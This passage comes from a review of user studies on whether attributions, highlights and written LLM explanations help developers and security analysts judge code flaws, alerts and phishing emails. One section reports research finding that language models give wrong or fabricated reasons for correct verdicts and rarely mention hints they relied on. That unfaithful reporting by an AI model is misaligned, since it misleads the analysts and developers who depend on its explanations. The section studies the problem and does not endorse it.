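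Annotator 3 was the least accurate with code only and judged just 10 of the 50 code-only cases. This made code only look better than it would have if the cases had been split evenly among annotators. If each annotator counts equally, LIME trails code only by about 3 points instead of 10, and the word-frequency method trails it by 15 instead of 18.

All three annotators, a doctoral student and two undergraduates, co-wrote the study. They didn't know which method had produced the highlights, but they could see when there were none. Since the team had designed one of the methods, wishful thinking was more likely to favour the highlights than plain code. A bigger limitation is that none of the three was a database maintainer, the kind of person the tool is for.

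### Matching words without matching meaning

Liu and colleagues interviewed the annotators to find out why highlights might have hurt. The annotators said they first looked for exact matches, such as a file or variable name from the description. If they found none, they read the changed lines and tried to work out whether the change would fix the described flaw. Highlights help with the first step, which is already easy, but not with the second.

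In one case, the description said that an attacker could read local files on a server. The correct commit contained "file", "directory" and "path", which a person would connect with the description. The word-frequency method didn't highlight "file" because the word is common across the dataset, and it missed the other two because they weren't in the description. A wrong commit can also share more words with the description than the correct one, and the highlights then draw attention to the wrong commit.

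LIME had a different problem. The researchers always used it to find the words that supported the answer "this is the fix", even for the three wrong commits, so all four candidates could have highlighted evidence in their favour. Also showing the evidence against each commit, or the model's score for that commit, would have made the highlights easier to compare.

LIME also analysed only the piece of code that the model received. The median code change in the dataset was 645 tokens long, about ten times the length of that piece, so LIME could not highlight most of a typical change, whether or not that code mattered.

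These explanations are plausible, but they come from interviews held after the results were known, and the accuracy gap they are meant to explain may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also report no timings, so we can't tell whether highlights made the work faster. And because the annotators didn't see the model's answer, the experiment didn't test whether highlights make people accept wrong answers.

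### Developers using highlights on their own code

Professional developers have tried highlights under more realistic conditions, but without a comparison group. *Closing the Gap* (Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepVulGuard, an extension for a popular code editor that underlines suspected vulnerabilities, explains them and suggests fixes. Seventeen Microsoft developers ran it on projects they worked on or knew well, and talked through their reactions for an average of 28 minutes.

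Developers' comments on localisation, meaning where the tool placed its highlights, were mostly critical. Steenhoek and colleagues report that 58% of these comments called the highlights incomplete, 21% called them helpful, and 21% asked for them in a more useful place, such as where the unsafe data enters the program. These are percentages of comments, not of developers, so one person could have made several. Steenhoek and colleagues don't give the number of comments, but it could be as small as 19, since 11 out of 19 is 58%.

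The developers also used "incomplete" in a narrow sense, to describe highlights that covered only part of a word, string or function call. They wanted the whole expression or line highlighted. One of them saw an underline begin in the middle of a word and wondered if the tool had marked the wrong line. The tool was designed to mark individual tokens, but such highlights made some developers trust it less. Extending each highlight to the nearest complete expression would be an easy improvement.

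DeepVulGuard's detector learned from 1.3 million labelled alerts to predict which tokens are vulnerable. A highlight is therefore a second prediction, about where the flaw is. It isn't an attribution in the strict sense, because it doesn't show why the model raised the alert. The complaints about partial words would apply equally to token attributions, but the experiment didn't test whether attributions are faithful or useful.

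A more serious problem was that most alerts were wrong or irrelevant. Developers gave direct feedback on 51 alerts and considered only 18% of them useful. In about half the cases, the model lacked context. For example, it flagged code that redirects users to an address stored in a database, because an attacker might control the address. The developer knew that only the company could change that database. Even an accurate highlight on the redirect can't supply this information. The detector had reached 80% precision on a benchmark (four in five alerts were correct), so the benchmark was a poor guide to its performance on the developers' own projects.

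Still, 59% of the developers said they would keep using DeepVulGuard, which combined CodeBERT with GPT-4. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms.

### Rating a highlight when the answer is known

Several other tests asked people for their opinion of an explanation after telling them where the flaw was. *Coca* (Cao, Lo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that selects a few statements to explain why a graph-based detector flagged a function as vulnerable. Three master's students and two security experts each rated the explanations of ten vulnerable functions. They first saw a description of each flaw and the statements labelled as relevant to it in the dataset, then judged whether the explanation contained enough information and was short enough.

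Of the 50 ratings for information, 86% were positive, and only three ratings for length were negative. But the participants never had to decide whether a function was vulnerable, and they could use the labelled statements to fill any gap in an explanation. None of the 50 involved a safe function or a wrong prediction.

The gaps were probably common. In an automatic test with the same detector, Coca's explanations included an average of 48% of the labelled statements, and about 60% of the statements they selected were not labelled. The participants may have needed only some of the labelled statements to understand a flaw, or they may have judged the explanations generously because they already knew the answer. A test in which people look for the flaw themselves would help show which.

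*Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) describes two similar tests of WAVES, a tool that predicts which statements in a function are vulnerable. In the first, ten people saw five functions in which WAVES had found the flaw, and more than 70% agreed that its highlights helped them. This test therefore shows only what people think of correct highlights. Users would often get incorrect ones, because on the two datasets with labelled statements, the statement WAVES ranked first was vulnerable in only about 28% and 32% of the vulnerable functions.

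In the second test, ten people compared a correct highlight from WAVES with a wrong one from LineVul, the token-based detector described earlier. In four of the five cases, most preferred the correct highlight. In the other case, half found the wrong highlight at least as helpful as the correct one. The researchers suggest that this flaw was too hard to recognise even when the tool pointed to it. If so, reviewers may be unable to tell a correct highlight from a wrong one when a flaw is hard to recognise.

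Favourable opinions also don't guarantee better decisions. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a redesigned tool for written explanations scored higher on usability than its predecessor, but triage accuracy with the two tools was indistinguishable.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) describes an early test in which three engineers and research scientists at Facebook judged whether a model's predictions about 30 code changes were right. They saw which small changes to the tokens would have reversed each prediction. Because every case came with these explanations, the test couldn't measure how well the three would have done with the prediction alone.

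### Highlights on code written by AI

Better-controlled experiments have tested highlights on a related task, with programmers correcting code written by a language model. The highlights usually mark where the code may need to change instead of being attributions, but the experiments can still show whether coloured tokens help people find mistakes.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers at a technology company three pieces of faulty Python code to correct. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and once with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same number of characters, so any difference in their effects came from their position rather than the amount of highlighting.

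| Highlights | Average time (minutes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 | 38.3% |
| Least likely tokens | 9.58 | 30.0% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.61 | 50.0% |

Highlighting the least likely tokens had no benefit. These tokens were often harmless, such as a new variable name, for which the model had many equally good options. People were about a minute faster with highlights on the tokens likely to need editing than with highlights on the least likely tokens, a statistically significant difference. They were also 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, but this was only marginally significant. None of the differences in tests passed were significant. The ten-minute limit on each task may have hidden part of the effect.

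Vasconcelos and colleagues created the successful highlights by asking six other programmers to correct each piece of code, then highlighting the tokens that at least four of them had changed. A detector has no such corrections for new code. These highlights were close to ideal for the task, but the experiment, with 30 people, still couldn't establish that they improved accuracy. Attributions would probably do worse, since they often miss the flawed lines.

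Marks on code change how reviewers read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. The researchers highlighted some sections and labelled them as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. Reviewers looked longer at the labelled sections, up to 60% longer for complex code, but the lengths of their eye movements, which indicate how closely someone is reading, hardly changed.

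The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the reviewers found. The extra time may also be a reaction to the supposed AI author rather than the colour. The paper cites earlier eye-tracking work that linked looking longer at faulty code with finding more bugs. If attributions attract attention in the same way, they could help when they highlight the flaw and waste time when they highlight other code. A study could test both possibilities by tracking reviewers' eyes during a vulnerability review and scoring their answers.

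### Interactive highlights

The most encouraging result comes from *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), a coding assistant that highlights the points where the model could have made a significantly different choice. The user can click on a highlighted token to see the alternatives, each with a short explanation, and pick one. The assistant then rewrites the code that follows. Eighteen participants, mostly students, completed two programming tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives.

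The participants' code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the ordinary assistant. They also spent an average of 76 seconds before accepting a suggestion with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant. But they were about equally confident in their code with either assistant, even though much of it was still insecure.

HiLDe's list of alternatives may have made the difference, as in the case of password storage. Every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely, because the assistant suggested only a weak method. HiLDe listed stronger methods and explained why they were safer, so participants could find a better answer without knowing much about security. The highlight may have helped mainly by getting them to open the list. Even with HiLDe's highlights and alternatives, all the participants missed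 one vulnerability involving links between files.

The experiment had no group with the highlights alone, so it can't separate their effect from that of the alternatives and explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found no benefit from highlighting a model's uncertain tokens, which makes it more likely that the alternatives and explanations produced most of the effect. Both are also difficult to add to an attribution display, because a detector that only labels code doesn't generate a better version.

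No published experiment appears to compare interactive with static attributions on code, although suitable tools exist. For example, *TokenScope* (2026) describes a display that lets users inspect a code model's token scores and explore what it would have written after a different choice. The closest comparison is Liu, Lai and Tan's study on defendants and biographies, in which interactive controls made no significant difference to accuracy.

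A test of highlights on code should give all reviewers the same instructions, because a vulnerability warning also prompts them to think about security. In *Less is More*, an experiment with 150 developers, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code. If only the group with highlights knew to look for security flaws, a large improvement could come entirely from that knowledge.

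## Do explanations help people judge alerts and suspicious emails?

People can usually judge an alert or an email faster than a piece of code, so researchers can collect more decisions from each participant. But few experiments compare analysts who see attributions with analysts who see the same output without them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* says there is little research on how different trust signals affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of mistake is more serious than another.

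### Four styles of explanation for alerts

Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four styles of explanation in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, the study in which analysts praised a layered display. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 simulated alerts, four per style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the answer key beforehand.

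Every alert came with an AI recommendation. One explanation style added the AI's confidence, shown as bars and shades of colour, and another added two or three sentences of prose. The counterfactual style described a change that would alter the recommendation. For example, an alert would have a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Some alerts in this style also had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid style showed the confidence and let people open the prose.

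| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | First judgements changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Prose | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

At these speeds, an analyst would make about 153 correct and 63 wrong decisions an hour with prose, compared with about 155 correct and 34 wrong with the hybrid.

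The percentages are consistent with 62, 68, 75 and 79 correct answers out of 96 for each style, so the hybrid beat the counterfactuals by only four answers. It beat confidence alone by 17 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 5 to 29, assuming the answers are independent.

Rajhans reports a much clearer result, with a test ratio of 18.4. This ratio is the variation between styles divided by the unexplained variation in people's scores. If the answers were independent, these averages would typically give a ratio of about 3. People's scores must therefore have been unusually consistent, which is surprising because a single alert changes a person's score for a style by 25 points.

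Nobody saw a recommendation without an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the four styles helped. People made a first judgement before reading the explanation, but Rajhans doesn't report how accurate those judgements were, which would have been a useful comparison. With the hybrid style, people changed about 22 of 96 judgements. Accuracy rose from about 59% to 82% if every change was a correction, but didn't rise at all if as many changes were mistakes as corrections. Rajhans calls these changes justified, although the measure counts every change, right or wrong.

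Nobody saw attributions either. The counterfactuals come closest to attributions because they identify a feature that the recommendation depends on. But the recommendations came from a fixed set of rules, and a trained detector's output may not depend on such simple conditions.

Rajhans writes that novices relied too heavily on the prose, but gives no separate figures for wrong recommendations or for students. The "trust calibration" score, which was 54.2 with the confidence display and 77.9 with the hybrid, comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. Trust is well calibrated when it is high where the AI is right and low where it is wrong, which an average trust score can't show. Rajhans also advises against "high risk" and "low risk" labels, saying they led to hasty decisions, but the displays in the experiment were designed without such labels.

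### SHAP on intrusion alerts

Poinkar and Kazi (2026), in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*, made the comparison that Rajhans left out. They showed 24 professional analysts alerts from ExTriage, their intrusion detector, in three displays: the label alone, the label with SHAP scores, and the label with SHAP scores and a counterfactual. Each analyst judged 30 alerts per display. The average time fell from 47.3 seconds with the label alone to 15.4 with SHAP and 8.2 with both. Accuracy was 7.3 points higher with both than with SHAP alone. They report that accuracy was also higher with SHAP than with the label alone, but they don't say by how much or give the accuracy for any of the three displays.

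The gain in speed is hard to interpret. Poinkar and Kazi don't say in what order people used the displays, so some of the gain may come from practice. One of their tables also lists 47 seconds as the time for analysts working alone. If the "label only" group had no label, the comparison includes the benefit of seeing the detector's answer. A third of the alerts were borderline, and Poinkar and Kazi don't explain how they decided the right answers for these.

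Other parts of the paper contradict each other. Poinkar and Kazi write that the alert-ranking module doesn't affect classification, but in their results the detector's F1 score rises from 97.45% to 97.89% when they add the module. The score also rises when they add SHAP and the counterfactuals, which only explain outputs the detector has already produced.

The paper appeared in the *Iraqi Journal of Data Science* on 30 June 2026, about five weeks after submission. Several references have an access date of 11 July, which is after publication. Poinkar and Kazi cite a paper on companies' adoption of generative AI for a claim about analysts losing accuracy after 90 minutes. With this many problems, the results are poor evidence that SHAP helps analysts, even though the design addresses the right question.

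A better-documented experiment found no benefit. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 students to judge whether a model's positive predictions were correct. The model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, so the "alerts" had nothing to do with security. The students judged each case first with the model's confidence, then again with SHAP scores. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five points in either direction.

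The students had already answered once, so some may have kept their first answer. Weerts and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment, where 57 people saw some cases with SHAP and others without. Here the model predicted school mathematics results from 13 features. SHAP again had no significant effect, but the estimate was imprecise. The 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer with SHAP ran from half to 2.6 times the odds without it.

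The SHAP scores did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people mentioned the number of absences when explaining their answer with SHAP scores, compared with 2 of 20 without them. In the first experiment, some students also mentally adjusted the model's confidence when a SHAP score seemed unreasonable. An attribution can therefore affect how people reason without making them more accurate, which fits the very small average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis.

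### Fewer features, or a choice of features

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that selects the most relevant features of an intrusion alert. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, sorted 12 alerts by type of attack. They were right 65.4% of the time when they saw all the features and 86.5% when they saw only the selected ones. They were also faster with the selected features, taking 142 seconds per alert instead of 187.

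This result shows the effect of selecting features, not of SHAP. Participants evidently had SHAP scores in both cases, since they rated their use of the explanations almost equally with all the features and with the selected ones. They trusted the explanations slightly more when they saw all the features (5.23 against 4.95), although they also made far more mistakes then.

In a third, interactive version, people could switch between the selected features and the full set. Accuracy fell back to 65.4%. Some participants said this version felt like having two assistants, and they didn't know which to follow when the evidence differed. But everyone used the interactive version last, with the same four alerts, and all 13 people got the same one wrong. Tiredness or that one difficult alert could explain much of the fall.

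Analysts also need some training to read attributions on network data. Nadeem and colleagues found that LIME gave very low weights to every feature for almost all the connections they examined. These weights meant that LIME's confidence in the prediction was low in that region of the data, but an analyst might conclude that the connections were alike and should have the same label.

Other work on alerts and malware reports people's opinions instead of scoring their decisions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) uses self-reports from 15 people about an intrusion detector with SHAP, and proposes measuring behaviour in future work. Bhusal and colleagues showed SHAP results for their PDF malware detector to an expert, who found some features interesting because they were new indicators of malware. Like the features that were new to the Norwegian analysts, these might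 be shortcuts.

### When the AI clears a malicious email

The most informative experiment with working analysts used written explanations rather than attributions. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft tool that sorts reports of phishing (emails whose sender pretends to be someone trustworthy). Bono works for Microsoft, but the study reports analysts' results separately for the tool's right and wrong verdicts, which few others do.

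Bono randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. The second saw an AI tool's verdict on each email and could open a short written reason for it. The third saw the emails in the tool's order, with the suspicious ones first, but didn't know an AI had sorted them.

The tool had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the reason the tool had given for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one false alarm and one missed attack created this way.

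| Tool's verdict | Emails | Analysts right without AI | Analysts right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 4 | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correct | 19 | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, wrong | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| Harmless, wrong | 1 | 83% | 54% |

By these figures, accuracy over the whole queue rose from about 68% to 83%. The tool alone would have been right on 92%. Analysts caught about four of the five malicious emails with or without the tool, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. But their detection rate for the attack that the tool missed fell from 83% to 54%.

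On the 20 emails that the tool called harmless, each analyst with AI raised about four fewer false alarms on average but missed 0.29 more attacks. The verdicts therefore do more harm than good on these emails if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. Following the tool was otherwise reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were right.

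Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails the tool flags, since they usually agree with it about the rest. This would save a lot of time, but analysts would no longer catch the 54% of the tool's missed attacks that they caught in the study. They could instead judge a sample of the cleared emails without seeing the tool's verdict, as the group without AI did.

Bono also argues that analysts didn't simply accept the tool's "malicious" verdicts, because those with the AI tool spent 53% more time on malicious emails. But these emails came at the start of those analysts' queue, when people may work more slowly anyway. The study can't isolate the effect of the written reasons, because no group saw the verdicts without them.

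### Highlighting a claim that the reader can check

An experiment with highlights in emails had a more favourable result. For *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) built a phishing detector based on a check that a person could also do. The detector identifies the organisation the sender claims to represent, looks up that organisation's official email domains, and compares them with the sender's address. It raises an alert if the address doesn't match and the email asks the reader to do something, such as click a link.

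Twenty volunteers with a background in computing, aged 22 to 29, each judged ten emails after a five-minute tutorial. Half saw the plain emails, and the others saw the same emails with PiMRef's explanations, which highlighted the claimed identity and the request. Accuracy was 92% with the explanations and 69% without. The group with explanations also took less time per email (36.7 seconds against 50.2) and rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness.

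The design probably exaggerates the benefit of the highlights. A typical PiMRef explanation states that the email is phishing, while the other group received no help, so part of the gain may come from the detector's answer. All five phishing emails were invitations from conferences or journals, and all five genuine ones were account security notices, so anyone who noticed the pattern could sort them by topic. Because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, the highlights may also have raised scores by making people more willing to commit to an answer, in addition to correcting their mistakes.

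Liu, Teoh and colleagues don't report how people did when PiMRef was wrong, so the experiment can't measure overreliance.

Still, these highlights might help more than attributions because they give the reader something to check. If an email claims to come from the ACM, a professional society for computing, but its address ends in an unrelated domain, the reader can look up the society's real address. By contrast, *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) notes that SHAP and LIME only describe associations within a model.

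In the PiMRef study, D-Fence, one of the older phishing detectors, relied heavily on the number of "Received" lines, which record the servers that an email passed through. HelpHed, another older detector, gave a lot of weight to how the email encoded its content. An accurate attribution would highlight these details, but a reader couldn't use them to tell whether the sender was genuine.

PiMRef's highlights give readers evidence to check and accurately show why it flagged an email, because the alert disappears if either the mismatch or the request is removed. But readers can check this evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. In a test, PiMRef wrongly flagged 250 of 90,155 genuine emails, including a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter sent from the domain of its parent company, Dow Jones. A reader who checked the highlighted mismatch would find that it was real and might wrongly take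 the newsletter for phishing. Checking for a mismatch also doesn't help when an attacker sends an email from a genuine account they have taken over.

### What earlier phishing studies found

The wider evidence on highlighting is mixed. Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, reviewed 82 papers, 12 of which tested highlights or warnings. Eight found a benefit and four did not.

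These totals combine very different designs. Of the four studies that found no benefit, two highlighted a website's domain name, one gave people a news story about online risks, and one compared two kinds of browser toolbar. Several successful designs did more than add colour. One blocked the page with a warning box, and another temporarily disabled the link so that people had to read the warning. A simpler design, which highlighted information about the sender, helped in a study of 281 people.

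Baki and Verma also combined the results statistically and found a significant benefit. They could calculate an effect for only six studies, then removed the one on sender information because it differed too much from the others. Four of the remaining five were about websites and only one was about emails, so the combined result is weak evidence on whether highlighting text in an email helps. None of the 12 designs was an attribution display for a machine-learning model.

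More recent email tools do explain a model's output, but their tests often measure only people's opinions. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes a pilot in which 30 people, who could enter any email they liked, rated short explanations based on LIME scores. *APOLLO* (2024) similarly measured how people perceived phishing warnings written by a language model, not whether the warnings improved their decisions.

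### Why lay users may not stand in for analysts

People need to know what a highlight means before they can use it. Baki and Verma reviewed a study of 320 people in which highlighting the domain had no effect, but training people to look at links improved their performance. An analyst who already checks the sender's domain may gain little from seeing it highlighted. Two other studies in the review found that training helped novices and people with intermediate skill but not experts, and the same might be true of highlights.

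Analysts may still have something to gain. In Bono's experiment, analysts without AI judged about 68% of the emails correctly, close to the 69% for volunteers who saw no highlights in the PiMRef study, although the emails were different. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than those with more experience. Bono suggests this is because junior staff handle more reported phishing in their daily work. Studies should therefore record how often participants do the task being tested.

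Analysts' work also differs from that of ordinary users, who decide whether to trust one message, often from its text and sender alone. Bono's analysts could also inspect the email's source code, its attachments and a screenshot of the page behind each link, any of which might show what a highlight leaves out. The mix of emails differs too. Half of the messages in the PiMRef experiment were phishing, compared with about 12% in Microsoft's sample of emails reported by its employees, so false alarms matter more in an analyst's queue.

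## Are written explanations and linked evidence more useful than attributions?

Language models can now gather code, logs and screenshots for an analyst and write an explanation of what they show. This is closer to what many analysts ask for, because they often want context about an event more than details about the model.

Suppose a detector flags a connection from an office laptop. An attribution might show that the port number and start time raised the model's score. A written explanation might state that the laptop contacted a server that criminals use to control infected computers. Linked evidence would be the records behind that statement, such as the connection's log entry and a reputation service's page about the server.

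| | What it describes | What the analyst can check | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Parts of the input that affected the output | Whether changing a part changes the output | Anything the model didn't receive |
| Written explanation | The event or flaw | Claims about particular code or records | The model's actual reason |
| Linked evidence | Original records | The records themselves | Records that nobody collected |

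Even a faithful attribution is a poor account of the event. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that SHAP values can't prove that anyone acted with malicious intent.

A written explanation can describe code correctly without showing why a model judged it vulnerable. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model describes a C or C++ function and a separate network decides whether it is vulnerable. Two reviewers rated an average of 98.6% of the descriptions as fully correct, but the network was right about only 75.5% of the test functions. The descriptions helped the network, whose F1 score was 7.3 points higher than that of one trained on code alone, but they don't show a reader which observation,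 if any, decided the verdict.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Asking one model for both the verdict and the reason doesn't solve this. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example where Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, correctly classified a function as vulnerable. The flaw was a call to `strncpy` that could read beyond the end of a buffer, but the model's explanation identified a later call to `sprintf` as the flaw and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who trusted this explanation would have rewritten the wrong line and left the flaw in place.

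Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 known vulnerabilities and the corrected versions of the same code. GPT-5 compared each model's reason with a human-verified cause. The reason was wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. GPT-5 agreed with human experts about 95% of the time, so its mistakes can't explain most of that figure. But the ten models included old and small ones such as GPT-3.5, and newer models may do better.

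Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, examined four newer models on 64 pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions. The flaw was always a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. In one example, a misleading comment suggested that a function released an entry, when it only removed the entry from an index. Relying on the comment, the model reported a use-after-free on the next line. The code did contain a use-after-free, but several lines further down.

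Hu and colleagues state that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Their breakdown by model suggests that this figure may not apply to all four models. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as an earlier vulnerability, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of responses contained claims that nobody could verify from the code provided.

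Other evaluations are more favourable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human raters gave full marks to 93.6% of the explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5. Hu and colleagues' task was probably harder, because the two functions in each pair were nearly identical. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) also reports fairly good explanations, but a language model scored them, and only where the original model had correctly found an attack. The scores therefore don't cover explanations of false alarms, and an analyst also needs to know how convincing those are.

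Even a correct reason may not be the one the model used. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a result in which reasoning models, which write out steps before answering, mentioned the hints they used in only 1% to 20% of cases. In a logic-puzzle experiment described in *Lie to Me* (2026), one such model, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

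Hu and colleagues propose a system, VERA, that makes the prose easier to check. It requires the model to list each pointer, each operation on it, and whether the memory is allocated or released at that point. Software then compares the list with the code, using a language model where the comparison depends on meaning. In the example with the misleading comment, the list contains the false claim that the first function releases the entry, which the check can catch. VERA exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that a language model missed when it judged ordinary prose. A list that matches the code describes the flaw correctly, but it doesn't prove that the model reached its verdict that way.

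### Tests with developers

The main tests with people compare written explanations with a plain label or another text, not with attributions, so they can show whether written explanations help, but not whether they help more than attributions.

*Vul-RAG* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations based on past vulnerabilities. Its detector searches a collection for code that does a similar job, then gives a language model the cause of the earlier flaw and how developers fixed it. Six people with three to five years of C or C++ experience judged ten functions. They saw the detector's label for every function and, for five each, the knowledge about the earlier flaw as well. They were right 77% of the time with that knowledge and 60% with the label alone.

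Those percentages correspond to 23 and 18 correct answers out of 30. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 40. The result is promising, and it was a good choice to show everyone the label. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that 20 volunteers were 28.97% more accurate with written explanations when judging how far to trust another party. But those explanations justified the model's answers, so part of the gain may have come from the answers.

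Du and colleagues used only functions that their detector had flagged, some of them wrongly. They don't report accuracy separately for the false alarms, so it's unclear whether the knowledge helped people reject a wrong label. The researchers examined 21 false alarms for one type of flaw and found that 11 arose because the code avoided the flaw in a different way from the stored fix. The other ten came from irrelevant past cases. In both situations, an accurate account of an old vulnerability could easily mislead a developer into assuming that it applied to the new code.

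Johnson and colleagues' tool, SAFE, uses a language model only to explain warnings from static analysers, which find flaws using fixed rules. In a preliminary study, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots and decided whether warnings were real. They saw some warnings in an early version of SAFE and others in Qodana, an ordinary analyser. Average accuracy was 41% with SAFE and 40% with Qodana, yet 13 of the 20 preferred SAFE.

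The ten people who started with SAFE did much better with both tools than the ten who started with Qodana. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the order in which people used the tools, but the first group may have been more skilled.

Participants found the explanations too long, and some explanations presented false alarms as real flaws. After a workshop with 19 practitioners, Johnson and colleagues redesigned SAFE. It now starts with a one-sentence summary and shows the details on request. The language model must look up the analyser's rule and read the project's code before writing anything. The display also lists each step in the path of the unsafe data, with a link to the line of code, and keeps the analyser's original message.

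In the later experiment with 24 people, triage accuracy hardly differed between the old and new versions, but the new version may have helped people repair flaws. Participants proposed a correct fix for 41% of the real flaws with the new version and 19% with the old one. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of a better fix was 0.93 to 7.09, which includes 1, so the improvement could be due to chance. The accuracy comparison was also weak, because the 15-minute limit gave most people time for only two or three decisions per version.

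Trust in the tool's assessment barely changed, although the new version gave participants more to check. That isn't necessarily a failure, because half of the ten warnings were false alarms, and a good explanation should lower trust in those. Participants said the links helped them find and understand the problem, but they based their trust on their own reading of the code.

The path of unsafe data that SAFE shows is part of how the analyser reached its verdict, so it accurately explains the verdict and also describes the flaw. A display for a neural network can't easily do both.

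### An AI companion in a working SOC

Only a small share of the 87 main studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey had tested a tool in a real SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides such field evidence. Two of the researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts in a university SOC for 14 months. They built the Companion, a language-model agent that looks up addresses, searches logs, identifies a device's owner and drafts a report. It can't change any of the SOC's systems, and an analyst decides how to close each alert.

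Six other analysts used the Companion on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of the draft in 98 reports (91%), but kept its recommendation in only 74 (69%) and reached the same verdict in 72 (67%). They often kept the evidence and made the decision themselves. For example, the Companion's verdict was uncertain for 15 alerts about one kind of internet tunnel, but analysts closed them as harmless because they knew students often set up such tunnels on their own devices.

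Screenshots seem to have greatly increased analysts' use of the Companion. At first, it reported its lookup results only as text, and analysts used it on three alerts in four weeks. The researchers then added a screenshot of each source page. Analysts used the Companion for almost half of all alerts in the last four weeks, and 90% of the reports written after the change included screenshots from it. Analysts' growing familiarity with the Companion and better instructions for the model may also have contributed.

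A screenshot is useful because separate software captures the page, so the model can't invent it. The analyst can confirm what the reputation service returned without repeating the search. Fok and Weld consider this kind of quick check essential to a useful explanation. But a screenshot confirms only one fact, and it can't reveal a search that the Companion should have made but didn't.

The Companion and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven alerts, and Banstola and colleagues consider one of these disagreements a clear error by the Companion. That alert linked to an example of malware as background reading, and the Companion wrote as if that malware were on the computer. In another case, it invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst found this out by asking where the address had come from.

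These are only the errors that somebody noticed. The Companion called 38 alerts harmless, and analysts added no action to any of them. If one was a real attack, both would have missed it, and the case would appear in the records as agreement. Missed attacks of this kind were the main danger in Bono's phishing experiment. Nobody judged the 108 alerts independently, so the deployment shows that analysts found the drafts useful, but not that their decisions improved.

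The time savings are also uncertain. The three main users estimated savings of roughly 30% to 50%. One of them closed alerts in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15 minutes by hand, but nobody timed the manual work. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the Companion, and managers had restricted it to experienced staff.

### What attributions can add

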